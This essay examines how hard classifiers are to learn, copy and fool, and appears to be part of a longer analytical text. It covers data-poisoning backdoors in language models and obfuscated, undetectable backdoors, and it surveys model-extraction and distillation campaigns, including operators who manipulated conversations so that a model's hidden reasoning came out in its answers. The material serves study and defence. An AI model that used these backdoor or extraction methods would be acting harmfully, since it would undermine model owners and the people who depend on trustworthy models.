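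In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes a program that encrypts messages and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper can run the program too. If she encrypts a message $x$ as $y$, the pair $(y,x)$ is a labelled example of the decryption function, and she can make as many of these examples as she likes. If a fast algorithm could learn decryption from them, she could read everybody's messages to the receiver. In a secure public-key system, therefore, no fast algorithm can learn the decryption function, even though it has a short description and is easy to compute with the key.

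Kearns and Valiant look for the simplest functions that are hard in this way. They prove that a polynomial-time PAC learner for any one of three classes would break the RSA cipher and solve two other number problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The classes are Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines that read their input one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory) and threshold circuits of constant depth, which are a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds even if the learner only does slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its output takes. Using a broader type of formula therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, though it does for the lists of conditions in the first section.

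### Functions that no fast learner can predict

Kearns and Valiant built on an earlier result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who showed in 1986 how to make pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function $F_k$ has a secret key $k$. Even if a polynomial-time program can choose inputs one after another and receive the function's value on each, it has at most a negligible advantage in distinguishing $F_k$ with a random key from a table filled in by coin tosses.

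It follows that no such program can predict $F_k$ on a new input. The table's values are coin tosses, which nobody can predict, so a program that predicted $F_k$ noticeably better than chance could be used to tell the function from the table. Even after a million membership queries, the learner knows only those million values and is still right only half the time on all other inputs. By contrast, about 20,000 queries are enough to learn all the weights of the linear spam filter.

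### Why a trained classifier is easier to learn

If one-way functions exist, a large enough neural network can compute a pseudorandom function, so no fast algorithm can learn every function that networks compute. This doesn't make a deployed classifier hard to learn, because a training algorithm has already learned it from examples. Training works only if the labels of some inputs help predict the labels of others, which the outputs of a pseudorandom function must not do. A filter trained on pseudorandom labels would be wrong on about half of all new messages. Vorobeychik and Li's copying theorem proves that a deployed classifier can be learned if it comes from a class that some algorithm learns efficiently.

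*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares the weights of a network to the key of a block cipher, which scrambles fixed-length blocks of data. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the inputs. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and don't consider such attackers, so it would be very surprising if networks withstood them. The comparison is imperfect, because a cipher must give different outputs for different inputs, whereas a classifier is supposed to give many inputs the same label.

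A classifier's errors could still be much harder to learn than its correct answers, but this wouldn't necessarily make the classifier hard to fool. An email provider could even make the errors hard to learn on purpose, by using a pseudorandom function to pick one message in a thousand and reversing the spam filter's decision on it. No fast learner could predict which messages these are, but a spammer doesn't have to. He can send different versions of his advertisement until one gets through, which would take about a thousand attempts on average.

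### Backdoors installed through training data

In a backdoor attack, the defender tries to learn the attacker's secret, which is a rule that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. The attacker can install this rule by poisoning the training data, for example by adding messages that share a certain property and pairing each with the response the attacker wants. If the rule were as hard to learn as a pseudorandom function, the defender could block every trigger it found and still be unable to predict the next one.

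Kaneko (October 2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this can't happen if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and $0$ otherwise. The attacker trains a model on $m$ examples labelled by $V$, and the model misbehaves on most triggers and few other inputs, so checking whether it misbehaves on $x$ predicts $V(x)$ well. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a fast algorithm for learning $V$ from $m$ examples, and a defender with $m$ examples of the same kind can run it too. If no fast algorithm can learn $V$, the attacker can't install it this way.

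A secret key doesn't change the conclusion. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the second, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights and added up the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the first rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. For the second rule, both stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their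 training examples.

The weights in the second rule amount to a 160-bit key, so a few hundred labelled lists could in principle determine them. The models had far more lists than that and failed because their training method couldn't use the information in them. With only 16 numbers, the problem is too small to count as cryptographically hard, so the experiment is evidence about the limits of gradient-based training, not those of every fast algorithm.

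In a further test, a text was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. With correctly labeled examples, the defender needed either as many as the attacker or about three times as many, which was the next sample size Kaneko tried. When the defender instead had to find likely triggers with an existing search tool and label them by watching the model, it mostly failed to learn the ten-string rule from 10,000 examples.

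This difficulty limits the theorem, which assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers. A defender who has seen only a few is sample-limited, and the attacker is safe until the defender has seen enough. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Known cryptographic backdoors use methods like these.

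The same reasoning applies to a defender's own classifier. An attacker who has as many correctly labelled messages as the provider, and knows how the provider trained its filter, can run the same training and get a filter about as accurate. The new filter may make different mistakes, though, so the attacker still doesn't know which mistakes $f$ makes.

### Detecting a backdoor with and without a time limit

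*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change the model in any way. The paper's game uses a class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$ and goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and a classifier $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs.
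4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the classifier and has to say which case it is.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing $f$, they could start from a classifier with an oddity at the trigger and then remove the oddity, and the defender could not tell which of the two classifiers was the original.

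If the defender has unlimited time, its best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\epsilon)\right).$$

The defence therefore works if $\epsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, and the VC dimension determines what is possible, as it does for PAC learning. The defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the classifier it was given, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions differ from the classifier's label. The samples must be small enough that they rarely contain an input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. For linear filters with 1,000 features and $\epsilon$ of one in a million, each sample can have about 200,000 messages, and the defender wins at least 98% of the time.

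The defence fails when $\epsilon$ is as large as $1/d$. For example, if the mail consists of a thousand equally common one-word messages, an attacker who reverses the label of "invoice" changes the label on a thousandth of the mail. The other 999 labels give no information about this one, so the defender can't tell whether it has been reversed.

A defender with limited time can still win if a fast algorithm learns the class, because it can use that algorithm to make the predictions. It can sometimes win without learning. For example, with small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applied to the input before reaching an answer, since a rule that affects very few inputs must lie deep in the tree.

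For polynomial-size circuits, which include nearly any program one could run, no fast defence exists under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscating programs means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker takes an obfuscated pseudorandom function as $f$. For $f^*$, it uses a version of the key that works everywhere except at $x^*$, writes the wrong answer for $x^*$ into the program, and obfuscates the result. The defender has the whole program but can't find the special case, and it can't predict the right answer from other inputs because the function is pseudorandom. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always win, because the two functions differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs. Christiano and colleagues thus find the same two difficulties as in learning. The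 defender may lack sufficient information, which depends on the VC dimension, or may be unable to use it in time, which depends on cryptographic assumptions.

Even a cryptographically hidden backdoor that nobody can detect may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results. Each call is on a random input, so all three are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of $u$ almost always gives the right sum, without the user having to find out where the errors are. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this method to remove backdoors from tasks where the ground truth is close to a linear function, a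 polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions.

### The two assumptions compared

| | Limit on data or queries | Limit on computing time |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender assumes | The attacker has too few labelled examples, or too few answers from $f$ | The attacker can't solve a particular problem, such as factoring large numbers, in any feasible time |
| Proved or conjectured | Mathematicians have proved the lower bounds, mostly for worst cases and artificial tasks. That a real attacker is short of data is a claim of fact | The hardness is a conjecture. The proofs show that breaking the system would solve the hard problem |
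| How the attacker's cost grows with the defender's effort | At best in proportion, for the bounds on nearest neighbours and on PAC learning | Exponentially in the length of the key, if exhaustive search is the best attack |
| Public testing | Little that carries over, since each classifier and data set is a new case | Decades of attempts on a few shared problems |
| After a leak | Leaked labels stay correct, and a leaked model usually has to be retrained | The defender generates a new key |

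The two assumptions leave different things uncertain. A cryptographer can be confident that no attacker will carry out $2^{128}$ operations, but has no proof that an attack needs that many. A defender who relies on scarce data may have a proof that an attack needs a million examples, but can't be sure that the attacker doesn't have them. The attacker may buy the data, or may already know the labels, as a spammer does.

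Conjectures about computational hardness can fail too. A large quantum computer would break RSA, so cryptographers are replacing it. But everyone who relies on factoring being hard relies on the same conjecture, so each failed attempt to refute it gives all of them more reason to trust it. By contrast, public testing has mostly counted against defences of classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly. Kurian and Aysu proposed a training method as the first defence against attackers who recover a network's weights from its answers, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that breaks it.

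### What more effort gains the defender

At the earlier illustrative price of a dollar per thousand queries, the nearest-neighbour bound of Głuch and Urbanke implies that an attacker must spend on the order of $1,000 when the defender has a million training examples. Doubling the data doubles that cost. To raise it to a billion dollars, the defender would need $10^{12}$ labelled examples, which would take one person about 700,000 working years to label at five seconds each.

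If exhaustive search is the only way to break a cipher with a $k$-bit key, an attacker needs up to $2^k$ attempts. One more bit doubles this number, and twenty more bits multiply it by about a million. The defender only has to store twenty more bits and do slightly more work for each message. The standard cipher AES uses 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes the defender about 40% more work and multiplies the number of attempts in an exhaustive search by $2^{128}$.

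With a proportional bound, the defender may spend more than the attacker however large the system becomes. If labelling costs $15 an hour, each labelled example costs the defender about two cents, while the extra query it forces the attacker to make costs a tenth of a cent. The defender still gains some security if it needs the data for accuracy anyway, but buying data only for security would be a poor use of money.

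The comparison slightly overstates cryptography's advantage, because not every type of key doubles the attacker's work with each added bit. Known methods of factoring are much faster than trying every divisor, so an RSA key has to be thousands of bits long. Even so, lengthening an RSA key adds far less computation for the defender than for the attacker.

### Secrets that can serve as a key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding the design as well can make an attack harder, because attackers first have to work out how the system works, but it argues from decades of experience that secrecy has indirectly weakened systems. A leaked design is also much harder to replace than a key, which takes a moment to generate.

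Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers by allowing a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

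Training data meets these conditions only in part, and it is a very poor key against a sample-limited attacker. If a million labelled messages leak, the provider can't invalidate the labels, and anyone who has the messages can use them to learn the ground truth. The leaked messages become less useful only as spam changes.

Against a query-limited attacker, the training sample works much more like a key, because this attacker knows everything except the sample and any random choices made in training. Suppose a provider has two million labelled messages and trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on a secret random half. There are nearly $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ ways to choose the half, and choosing again takes no training and no new labels. Someone who steals the whole collection still doesn't know which messages are in use. No theorem covers this scheme, but its errors depend on many independent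 choices, which is the property that the proof for the two lines relies on. An attacker can still extract the secret, because each answer may reveal up to one bit of it, so the provider would have to choose a new half before an attacker had collected too many answers.

A random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, looks more like an ordinary key because it is short. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a classifier with a secret block that depends on a key, while the attacker may know the architecture and the training data. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classifying it. Replacing that key means retraining the model, which takes far more computation than generating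 a new cipher key.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues tested how much protection a 64-bit seed gives. Their defence fits a small neural network to each image and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. The seed determines how the fitting starts and proceeds. Attackers who knew everything except the seed did much worse with standard methods. But the researchers also designed an attack that doesn't need the seed. The attacker trains a substitute for the secret transformation, adjusting it until the known classifier labels the training images correctly, and then uses it to prepare adversarial examples. This attack defeated an earlier key-based defence and was more successful than other methods against their own, although their defence still hindered it. They do not claim that the classifier is robust.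 A 64-bit seed forces an attacker to try up to $2^{64}$ values only if the attack requires the seed, and here the attacker could learn a substitute for the transformation from data.

Głuch and Urbanke do have a theorem about added randomness. It covers a defence that wraps any accurate classifier in random smoothing and a random partition of the input space, and at most doubles its error. If the two classes are a distance $s$ apart and the attacker may move inputs by $r$, the number of queries needed is at least of order

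$$\frac{s}{r\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. With 1,000 features, and leaving out constants, a guarantee of 1,000 queries requires $r$ to be less than about one part in 30,000 of the distance between the classes. To double the guarantee, the defender has to settle for protection against changes half as large. A longer seed doesn't improve this bound.

Keys can also limit how far the damage spreads. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) suggests that a manufacturer sell versions of a product with different keys, so that an attack developed on the consumer version fails on the industrial one. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into networks for the same purpose, but acknowledges that an attacker with access to one system can still find adversarial examples for it. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combines several models, each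 with its own key. With four models, accuracy under attack stayed high after one key leaked, whereas a single-key model loses much of its accuracy if its key leaks.

Weights are the least suitable of these secrets. They contain far more bits than any cipher key, but an attacker can extract them, as the attack on the linear filter shows, and replacing them requires retraining the model. Retraining may not stop an attack that already works, because adversarial examples often fool different models trained on similar data, as Rusu and colleagues note.

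## What it has cost to learn deployed models

The query counts in the earlier sections come from theory and apply to idealised targets. Since 2016, researchers have measured what it takes to learn real commercial models, and in 2026 AI developers published figures for large campaigns that they accuse competitors of running. These figures are hard to compare because the attackers had different goals. Some wanted a copy that could do the target's job, while others only wanted to find inputs that the target gets wrong, and a much worse copy can be enough for that.

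### Exact copies of small models

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models from two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. These services train a model on data that a customer uploads, and programs can then query the model over the internet. The researchers extracted only models they had trained in their own accounts.

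Researchers copied a model at Amazon that recognises digits, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. The largest of their four attacks, on a decision tree at BigML, took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with their targets on every input the researchers tested. BigML charged from about 10 cents to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so copying the decision tree cost between 40 cents and $20.

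These attacks were so cheap because the services returned more than a label. They also gave a confidence value, such as 0.93. For logistic regression, a common linear method, this value is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta.$$

Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$, so $d+1$ answers are enough to solve for all of them when there are $d$ features. For the spam filter with 1,000 features, that is 1,001 queries, compared with 20,000 when the attacker sees only verdicts. The counting argument still holds, because a confidence value with six decimal places can carry about twenty bits, whereas a verdict carries one.

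Withholding the confidence values makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks that use only labels. These needed up to 100 times as many queries, and for several types of model the copies matched the target on more than 99% of inputs. Copying the second Amazon model took 1,485 queries with confidence values. A hundred times as many would have cost about $74 at 50 cents per thousand queries, the lowest price Google then let model owners charge.

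Since then, models have grown much faster than anyone's ability to copy them exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why the methods that recover every weight of a small network fail on large language models. An attacker can't change text by tiny amounts, as it can numbers. Large language models also contain components that the methods can't handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network yet extracted in full. Most attacks now aim for an approximate copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that the vast majority of attacks train a substitute on the target's answers.

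### Fooling a classifier with a poor copy

A copy of a classifier can be far from accurate and still help an attacker. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They had uploaded 50,000 images, and MetaMind had automatically trained the classifier on them. The classifier labelled 95% of new digits correctly and returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, used 6,400 queries to have the classifier label these digits and variants of them, and trained a surrogate model on the labels.

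The surrogate labelled only 67% of test digits correctly. The researchers then altered 10,000 test digits to fool the surrogate, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 79% of them too. They repeated the attack on digit classifiers at Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained with 800 queries, and it succeeded 96% and 89% of the time. At Google's minimum price, 800 queries would have cost 40 cents.

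Papernot and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well attacks transfer from it to the target. In an experiment with traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy did about as well as others with 71%, or better. This may be because the attacker only needs a direction in which to push the input, not knowledge of exactly where the target errs. The researchers found that the directions to which their surrogates were most sensitive correlated with those of the targets. The attack without queries on Głuch and Urbanke's two lines works for a similar reason.

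How well an attack transfers depends a lot on how much the attacker may change the input. The success rates above are for attacks that could change every pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. People can still read the digit after such a change, but the change is noticeable. In tests on a classifier the researchers had trained themselves, a limit of 25% gave a transfer rate of 22%, and a limit of 50% gave 85%. A spammer has similar freedom to add words, but someone altering a passport photograph can't make such large changes.

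The targets in these experiments were small by today's standards. Papernot and colleagues expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries, and their traffic-sign experiment started from 500 or 1,000 images instead of 100. But an attacker today can often start from a public model that already handles images or text well, and may need few or no queries to turn it into a surrogate.

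### A spam filter that revealed its scores

In 2019, security researchers Pearce and Landers copied part of a commercial email filter, Proofpoint's email protection product. The product wrote spam scores into the headers of the messages it processed. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe collecting scored messages and training a "copy-cat" model on them. According to MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2019-20634*, anyone could build such a model from the scores and learn from it. The researchers used what they learned to get past the live system, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

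Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this achieved. The company says the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also says it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of its customers use a newer engine as well, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The attack also depended on downstream mail servers that returned messages for invalid addresses with the scores still attached. Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10.

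Proofpoint had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but its technical points matter. If each recipient has a different scoring model, an attacker who has learned one must partly start again for the next. Updates every five minutes give less protection if most of the words that lower a score today still lower it tomorrow. It is unclear from either account how many messages the copy would have helped an attacker get past the filters of a customer who used both engines.

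The attackers paid no fee for the filter's answers, which came with ordinary mail. The number of queries they made is also a poor measure of the effort the next attacker would need, because Pearce and Landers published their code and the scored data, so others could build the same model without sending any messages.

### One layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues carried out the most precise extraction from a large commercial model. A language model generates text in small units called tokens. Its last layer turns an internal list of $h$ numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Since the scores are computed from only $h$ numbers, every possible list of scores lies in a space of $h$ dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than $h$ complete lists can therefore measure $h$, the width of the model, and recover the weights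 of the last layer up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The services didn't return complete lists of token probabilities. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens, with their probabilities, but it also let users raise or lower any token's score, so the researchers could move other tokens into the top five a few at a time. For OpenAI's small model *ada*, they recovered the width (1,024) for $1 and the whole layer for $4, with fewer than 20 million queries. Measuring the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost $200, and they estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

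Queries in these attacks cost much less than the illustrative dollar per thousand used in the earlier sections. A thousand queries to *ada* cost about a fiftieth of a cent, if the number of queries was close to the stated limit. At that price, the 20,000 queries needed to copy the linear spam filter would cost less than a cent, and the ten million verdicts needed to copy it from ordinary mail would cost about $2. A bound on queries has no fixed dollar value, because providers set their prices to attract customers, not to deter attackers.

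One layer is a small part of a language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Hiding the probabilities alone wouldn't have stopped them, because another version of the attack didn't need the probabilities. That version took about fifteen times as many queries and still required control over the scores.

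A model that outputs a long list of numbers is easier to copy approximately. An embedding model turns a text into such a list, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and search engines use these lists to find related documents. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes training copies of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. The models' outputs cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the entire project cost less than $300 before tax.

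### Capabilities copied on a large scale

The attackers in all of these studies were researchers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying from its language model Claude on a much larger scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says the companies did this to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

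MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic attributed them to the companies based on network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other firms.

The average account made only about 670 exchanges. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic did not publish what the companies paid. At an assumed five cents per exchange, the total would be $800,000. That is a large sum for a spammer, but not for a company that trains language models.

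In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies, including the three that Anthropic had named, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). According to the agencies, the companies cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. An attacker on a flat subscription pays nothing extra for each query, up to any usage limit.

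On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, an internal record that it keeps out of final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated their conversations with the models so that the protected reasoning came out in the answers, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. Encryption did not prevent this because the model had access to the reasoning and answered questions from strangers.

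These accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and presents distillation as a reason to keep them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported the accusation, and China has publicly rejected such claims. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the American developers are also accused of training their models on other people's data without permission. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains from the copying were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

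In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The same reduction would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's entire campaign, as Anthropic described it in February, was at the lower end of that range.

The table collects these costs. The prices for the digit classifiers assume Google's minimum rate.

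| Target | What the attacker saw | Queries | Price | Quality of the copy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and BigML models (Tramèr and colleagues) | Labels and confidence values | 650 to 4,013 | $0.40 to $20 for the largest | Agreed on all tested inputs | Demonstration |
| Digit classifiers at MetaMind, Amazon and Google (Papernot and colleagues) | Labels | 800 to 6,400 | $0.40 to $3.20 | As low as 67% accuracy | Evasion, with 79–98% success |
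| Proofpoint's spam score (Pearce and Landers) | Scores in mail headers | A collection of scored emails | No fee per message | Partial, since the score was an intermediate result | Evasion |
| Last layer of *ada* (Carlini and colleagues) | Probabilities of the top five tokens | Under 20 million | $4 | Nearly exact, for one layer | Demonstration |
| Two embedding models (*Can't Hide Behind the API*) | Embeddings | One set of training texts | Under $300 | Approximate | Demonstration |
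| Claude (Anthropic) | Text | Over 16 million | Not published | "Substantial" gains, according to Anthropic | Training competing models |

### Copying a skill and finding errors

The largest number in the table is not the cost of evading a classifier. Researchers call a copy accurate if it does the task well, and high-fidelity if it gives the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones. A company that distils a language model such as Claude wants accuracy. It wants the new model to write good programs, but doesn't need it to repeat Claude's mistakes and would prefer that it made fewer.

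To evade a classifier, an attacker needs to find inputs it gets wrong, or at least a direction that leads to them. Against classifiers at Amazon and Google, 800 queries and a crude surrogate were enough, although a surrogate that misreads a third of all digits would be worthless as a product. Conversely, a copy that agrees with a mail filter on nearly all ordinary mail may still reproduce none of its errors. A defender therefore cannot infer much about how hard a classifier is to evade from how hard it is to copy accurately, or vice versa.

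In practice, attackers often copy a model so that they can evade it, and Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes model stealing this way. Oliynyk and colleagues leave out papers that only use known stealing methods to prepare evasion attacks, so the costs in their survey are mostly for copying a model well, not for evading it.

The distillation campaigns show that a well-funded attacker can afford sixteen million exchanges, more than the ten million verdicts needed for a close copy of the linear spam filter.

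Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against fixed criteria and used the grades to train its own model. This amounts to buying labels from a language model. A sample-limited attacker, who lacks correct labels, could have a language model label mail in the same way, and would no longer need a person to spend seven years labeling ten million messages. The labels would include the language model's mistakes, so this works against a filter only if the language model makes considerably fewer mistakes than the filter does.

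### Knowledge that takes no queries

A query limit assumes that the attacker can learn about the target only by querying it. Real attackers usually know a good deal about the target beforehand, so a lower bound on queries can overstate how much work they have left.

Some of this knowledge comes from public models. *Can't Hide Behind the API* says Cohere's embedding model was easy to copy because it was probably built from BERT, a language model that anyone can download. The attackers started their copy from BERT too, so they only had to learn how Cohere's model differed from it. They could guess the model's origin because Cohere had published its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which was BERT's.

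Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a provider builds a mail filter on the best closed model, an attacker could therefore have a public model of similar general ability within about four months. The attacker can run it as often as it likes without being noticed, to label messages or prepare attacks. The two models may make different errors, so the attacker would still have to check whether its attacks work on the filter. That may take only a few queries, since each one shows whether an attack works.

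Data similar to the target's training data can also help an attacker. When Papernot and colleagues started their experiment at MetaMind with 150 images from the same public collection as the target's training data, instead of 100 digits they had drawn themselves, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 67% to 81%, while the attack's success rate rose only from 79% to 84%. Part of the improvement may come from the larger number of images.

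An attacker can also use answers that somebody else requested. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of other people's conversations with language models. The buyers make no queries themselves, and the logs come from legitimate accounts. Because the buyers can't choose the questions, they are like a learner who has to take random examples instead of one who makes membership queries. This may hardly matter for copying a general skill, since ordinary users ask about the things that people want a model to do, but it would matter more for finding rare errors.

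These sources of knowledge don't cover every task. Public models are trained on widely available text and pictures, so they help an attacker with spam or traffic signs. They contain little about which of an insurer's customers made a claim. The tasks where an attacker gets the least help are largely those where correct labels are scarce to begin with.

### What a query count leaves out

Counting queries can also make an attack look easier than it is. In the attacks on Amazon and BigML, researchers could send any input to a model in their own account without raising suspicion. A spam filter is harder to query this way, because every message it blocks is evidence against the sender.

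Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged queries separately, because a query that the system flags as bad may get the attacker's account slowed down or closed, while a harmless one has almost no consequences. They found that existing attacks make many queries that get flagged, which probably makes them ineffective against systems that matter for security. Their own attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries in total.

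A binary search against the linear spam filter gets roughly half of its messages blocked, so an attack with 20,000 queries gets about 10,000 blocked. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked messages, the attacker needs a thousand accounts. The attacker could use fewer accounts by starting with permitted messages and moving in small steps towards the border with blocked ones. To find one weight to a precision of one part in a thousand, a binary search takes ten messages, about five of which are blocked. A search in small steps gets only one message blocked but may take a thousand messages. A provider can therefore make the attack much harder by limiting both blocked messages and total messages.

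A well-funded attacker can obtain a thousand accounts. The campaigns against Claude used 24,000, and resellers replaced the banned ones. The companies behind those campaigns had large budgets, and what they wanted was valuable enough to justify the expense. For a small-time spammer, a thousand accounts might cost more than the advertisement brings in.

Even a good surrogate doesn't always lead to a successful attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images altered by up to 30% of the brightness range to make it resist such changes. Attacks of that size, prepared on a surrogate, fooled the surrogate 94% of the time but the target only 1.3% of the time. When the attacker could alter the images by 40%, the success rate against the target rose to 10%. The target's training protected it, rather than the attacker's lack of knowledge, and that protection weakened when the changes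 were larger than those used in training.

### Which attackers to prepare for

There is little public evidence that criminals copy classifiers to evade them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a striking real-world example of the danger. The case is weak evidence because imitating a voice requires recordings of it and a program that can reproduce it, not a copy of a classifier.

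Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" that research has drifted away from practice. A gradient shows which small change to an input would most affect a model's output, and many published attacks depend on it. From three case studies and other evidence, they conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. They want researchers to describe attackers more precisely and consider the attacker's costs.

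*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers and holds that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. If a defence fails once the attacker knows the weights, its security depends on how much it costs to learn them or to find a substitute model, and the measured costs are often a few dollars. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge also stays valid when prices fall or somebody publishes a similar model.

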